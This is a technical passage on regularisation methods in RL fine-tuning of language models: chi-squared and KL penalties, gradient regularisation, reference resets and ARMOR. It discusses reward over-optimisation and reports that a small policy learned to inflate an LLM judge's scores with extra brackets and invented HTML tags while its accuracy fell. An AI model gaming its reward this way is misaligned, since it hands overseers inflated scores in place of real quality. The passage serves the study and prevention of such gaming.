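$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\Big(0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-c}{\beta}\Big)$$

where the constant *c* makes the probabilities sum to one. Probability now grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. In the three-reply moon example at β = 0.38, *c* is zero, and the policy gives A a probability of 92%, D 8% and B nothing. The true score is 0.84, compared with at most 0.44 under a KL penalty at any β. Lower values of β eventually favour D here too.

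The main difficulty with limiting chi-squared is reply length. If each token's distribution changes independently, KL adds up over tokens, but one plus chi-squared multiplies. In the 24-token example, the reference splits probability evenly between two tokens at every position and the policy gives one of them 84%, so KL is about 6 nats and chi-squared is about 9,000. At 48 tokens, KL doubles to about 12 nats and chi-squared is more than 80 million. A limit strict enough to make the guarantee useful could therefore prevent ordinary changes in wording.

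Sample estimates of the chi-squared penalty are also noisy, because a few replies with enormous probability ratios dominate the average. PPO would subtract β times the probability ratio from a reply's score instead of β times its logarithm, so a single unusual reply could overwhelm the rest of the batch. The calculations show why chi-squared protects better against rare exploits, but not that PPO can train reliably with it on long replies.

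### Flatter optima

Ackermann and colleagues change the optimiser instead. Their gradient regularisation penalises the squared size of the policy's gradient, which steers training towards regions where small changes in the weights barely affect the reward.

The argument assumes that true quality changes smoothly between similar replies. If the proxy gives very different scores to two nearly identical replies, at least one of the scores must be wrong. A policy at a narrow peak in the reward is more likely to write such pairs than one on a broad plateau, so flatter regions should have fewer of these errors. The proof covers policies that choose continuous actions with Gaussian noise, not policies that write text, so the evidence for language models is experimental.

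For each batch, the code computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again on the same replies. The difference between the two gradients is used to reduce the penalty. In one test on eight GPUs, the extra computation raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the replies took 7.4 seconds.

On the instruction-following task described earlier, gradient regularisation without a KL penalty reached win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% for Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. These are 1.6, 1.6 and 6.4 percentage points higher than with the tuned KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues also repeated the whole process, including SFT and reward-model training, twice more at 1.5 billion parameters. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty all three times, by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points. The KL penalty's win rate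 varied far more between repetitions, from 25.1% to 38.5%, so the starting model and reward model affected the result more than the type of regularisation did.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour regions where the reward model's error is broad and flat, though they saw no sign of this. A reward model that overrates length, for example, may create such a region by giving similar inflated scores to many long replies.

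### Moving the reference

In theory, training through *k* stages and resetting the reference to the current policy between them has the same effect as dividing β by *k*, but resets reached a higher gold reward than any fixed coefficient. Ackermann and colleagues compared a run that used β = 0.3 and reset every 200 steps with a run that used a fixed β of 0.06. At the point where the two should match in theory, their proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. Another run kept the original reference and lowered β in stages to β/2, β/3 and so on. It did better than a fixed β but not as well as the resets.

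They attribute the difference to the path that training takes. In each stage, the gradient first jumps and the reward rises quickly. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the reward model predicts the quality of the current policy's replies more accurately. The next stage then starts where the reward model is more reliable, and the new reference keeps the policy near that region. A lower β does not do this. Longer stages gave better results but took more computing time.

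The penalty's form may also have contributed. The theory assumes the correct KL gradient, but Ackermann and colleagues put their KL estimate in the loss. If they used k3, GRPO's usual estimator, the optimum has a different shape and *k* resets are not equivalent to dividing β by *k*.

With resets, a KL target of 6 nats applies to each stage separately if the controller measures KL from the latest reference. In the Gaussian case, completing five stages at the same β is equivalent to dividing β by five, which multiplies the divergence by 25. The final policy would be 150 nats from the original model even though no stage exceeded its target. A project that uses resets should therefore also track KL from the original SFT model.

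### When a stronger penalty only delays the decline

*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a KL penalty could stop a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from getting worse late in training. A program checked the model's answers, so the reward was accurate, but the training reward kept rising while accuracy on new competition problems fell.

They resumed training from the best checkpoint before the decline, using it as the new reference and trying different KL penalties. With β = 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still fell after a delay. With β = 1, it stayed stable but stopped improving. The k2 and k3 estimators gave the same pattern, so k3's faulty gradient cannot be the whole explanation.

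The researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty strongly penalises the policy for writing what the reference rarely writes, but only weakly for no longer writing what the reference often writes. If a policy keeps only a tenth of the reference's solutions, in their original proportions, the usual KL is ln 10 = 2.3 nats, while the KL in the opposite direction is infinite. In the experiments, raising β sharply reduced the usual KL but had much less effect on the KL in the opposite direction.

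ARMOR, their alternative, adds one correct answer from the reference to each group of sampled answers. It also trains a mixture of the policy and the reference. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 45.8% after 200 more steps. Used alone, the reference's answers kept training stable but gave smaller gains, while the mixture still led to a decline. The researchers chose checkpoints using one of the three tests, which may inflate the result on that test, but accuracy also rose on the other two.

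ARMOR depends on a program that can confirm the added answer is correct. A project with a learned reward would have to use that proxy to select the answer, so the proxy's mistakes could enter the batch. The finding about KL probably applies more widely, since the penalty does not require a chat model to keep the variety of its original replies.

### Why reasoning recipes drop the penalty

When a program checks answers, the error *h* in Wang and colleagues' inequality is zero for every reply, so moving far from the reference does not make the reward less accurate. A model may need to move far from the reference to learn to write long chains of reasoning. Removing the penalty lets it learn faster and saves the memory that the reference model would need. Wang and colleagues cite two 2025 recipes that successfully trained reasoning models without the penalty.

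Ackermann and colleagues directly tested what happens when the checker is less reliable. They trained Qwen models on school mathematics problems, first with a program checking the answers and then with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the judge, which could see the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

| Training | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
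|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the program supplied the reward, the penalty made almost no difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's accuracy by 8 percentage points. When the judge supplied it, the larger model trained without a penalty ended up far worse than before training. In the smaller model's runs, the policy learned to raise the judge's scores by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, while its accuracy fell. The penalty helped the smaller model by only 3.5 points, about the same as the variation between seeds.

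Learning can be narrow even when a program computes the reward. On a harder set of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without regularisation kept improving on the easiest fifth of questions after step 250, from 87.0% to 87.9%, but its accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. These differences are small, but they are consistent with the decline in the *ARMOR* experiments.

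A reward model for chat is more like the judge than the program, because the policy can raise its score without giving a better answer. Wang and colleagues' PPO runs show that a small chat model can improve when trained on such a score without a KL penalty, but the gold reward eventually falls while the proxy reward rises. Gao and colleagues found that early stopping can match a penalty, but a project still needs some measure other than the proxy to decide when to stop.
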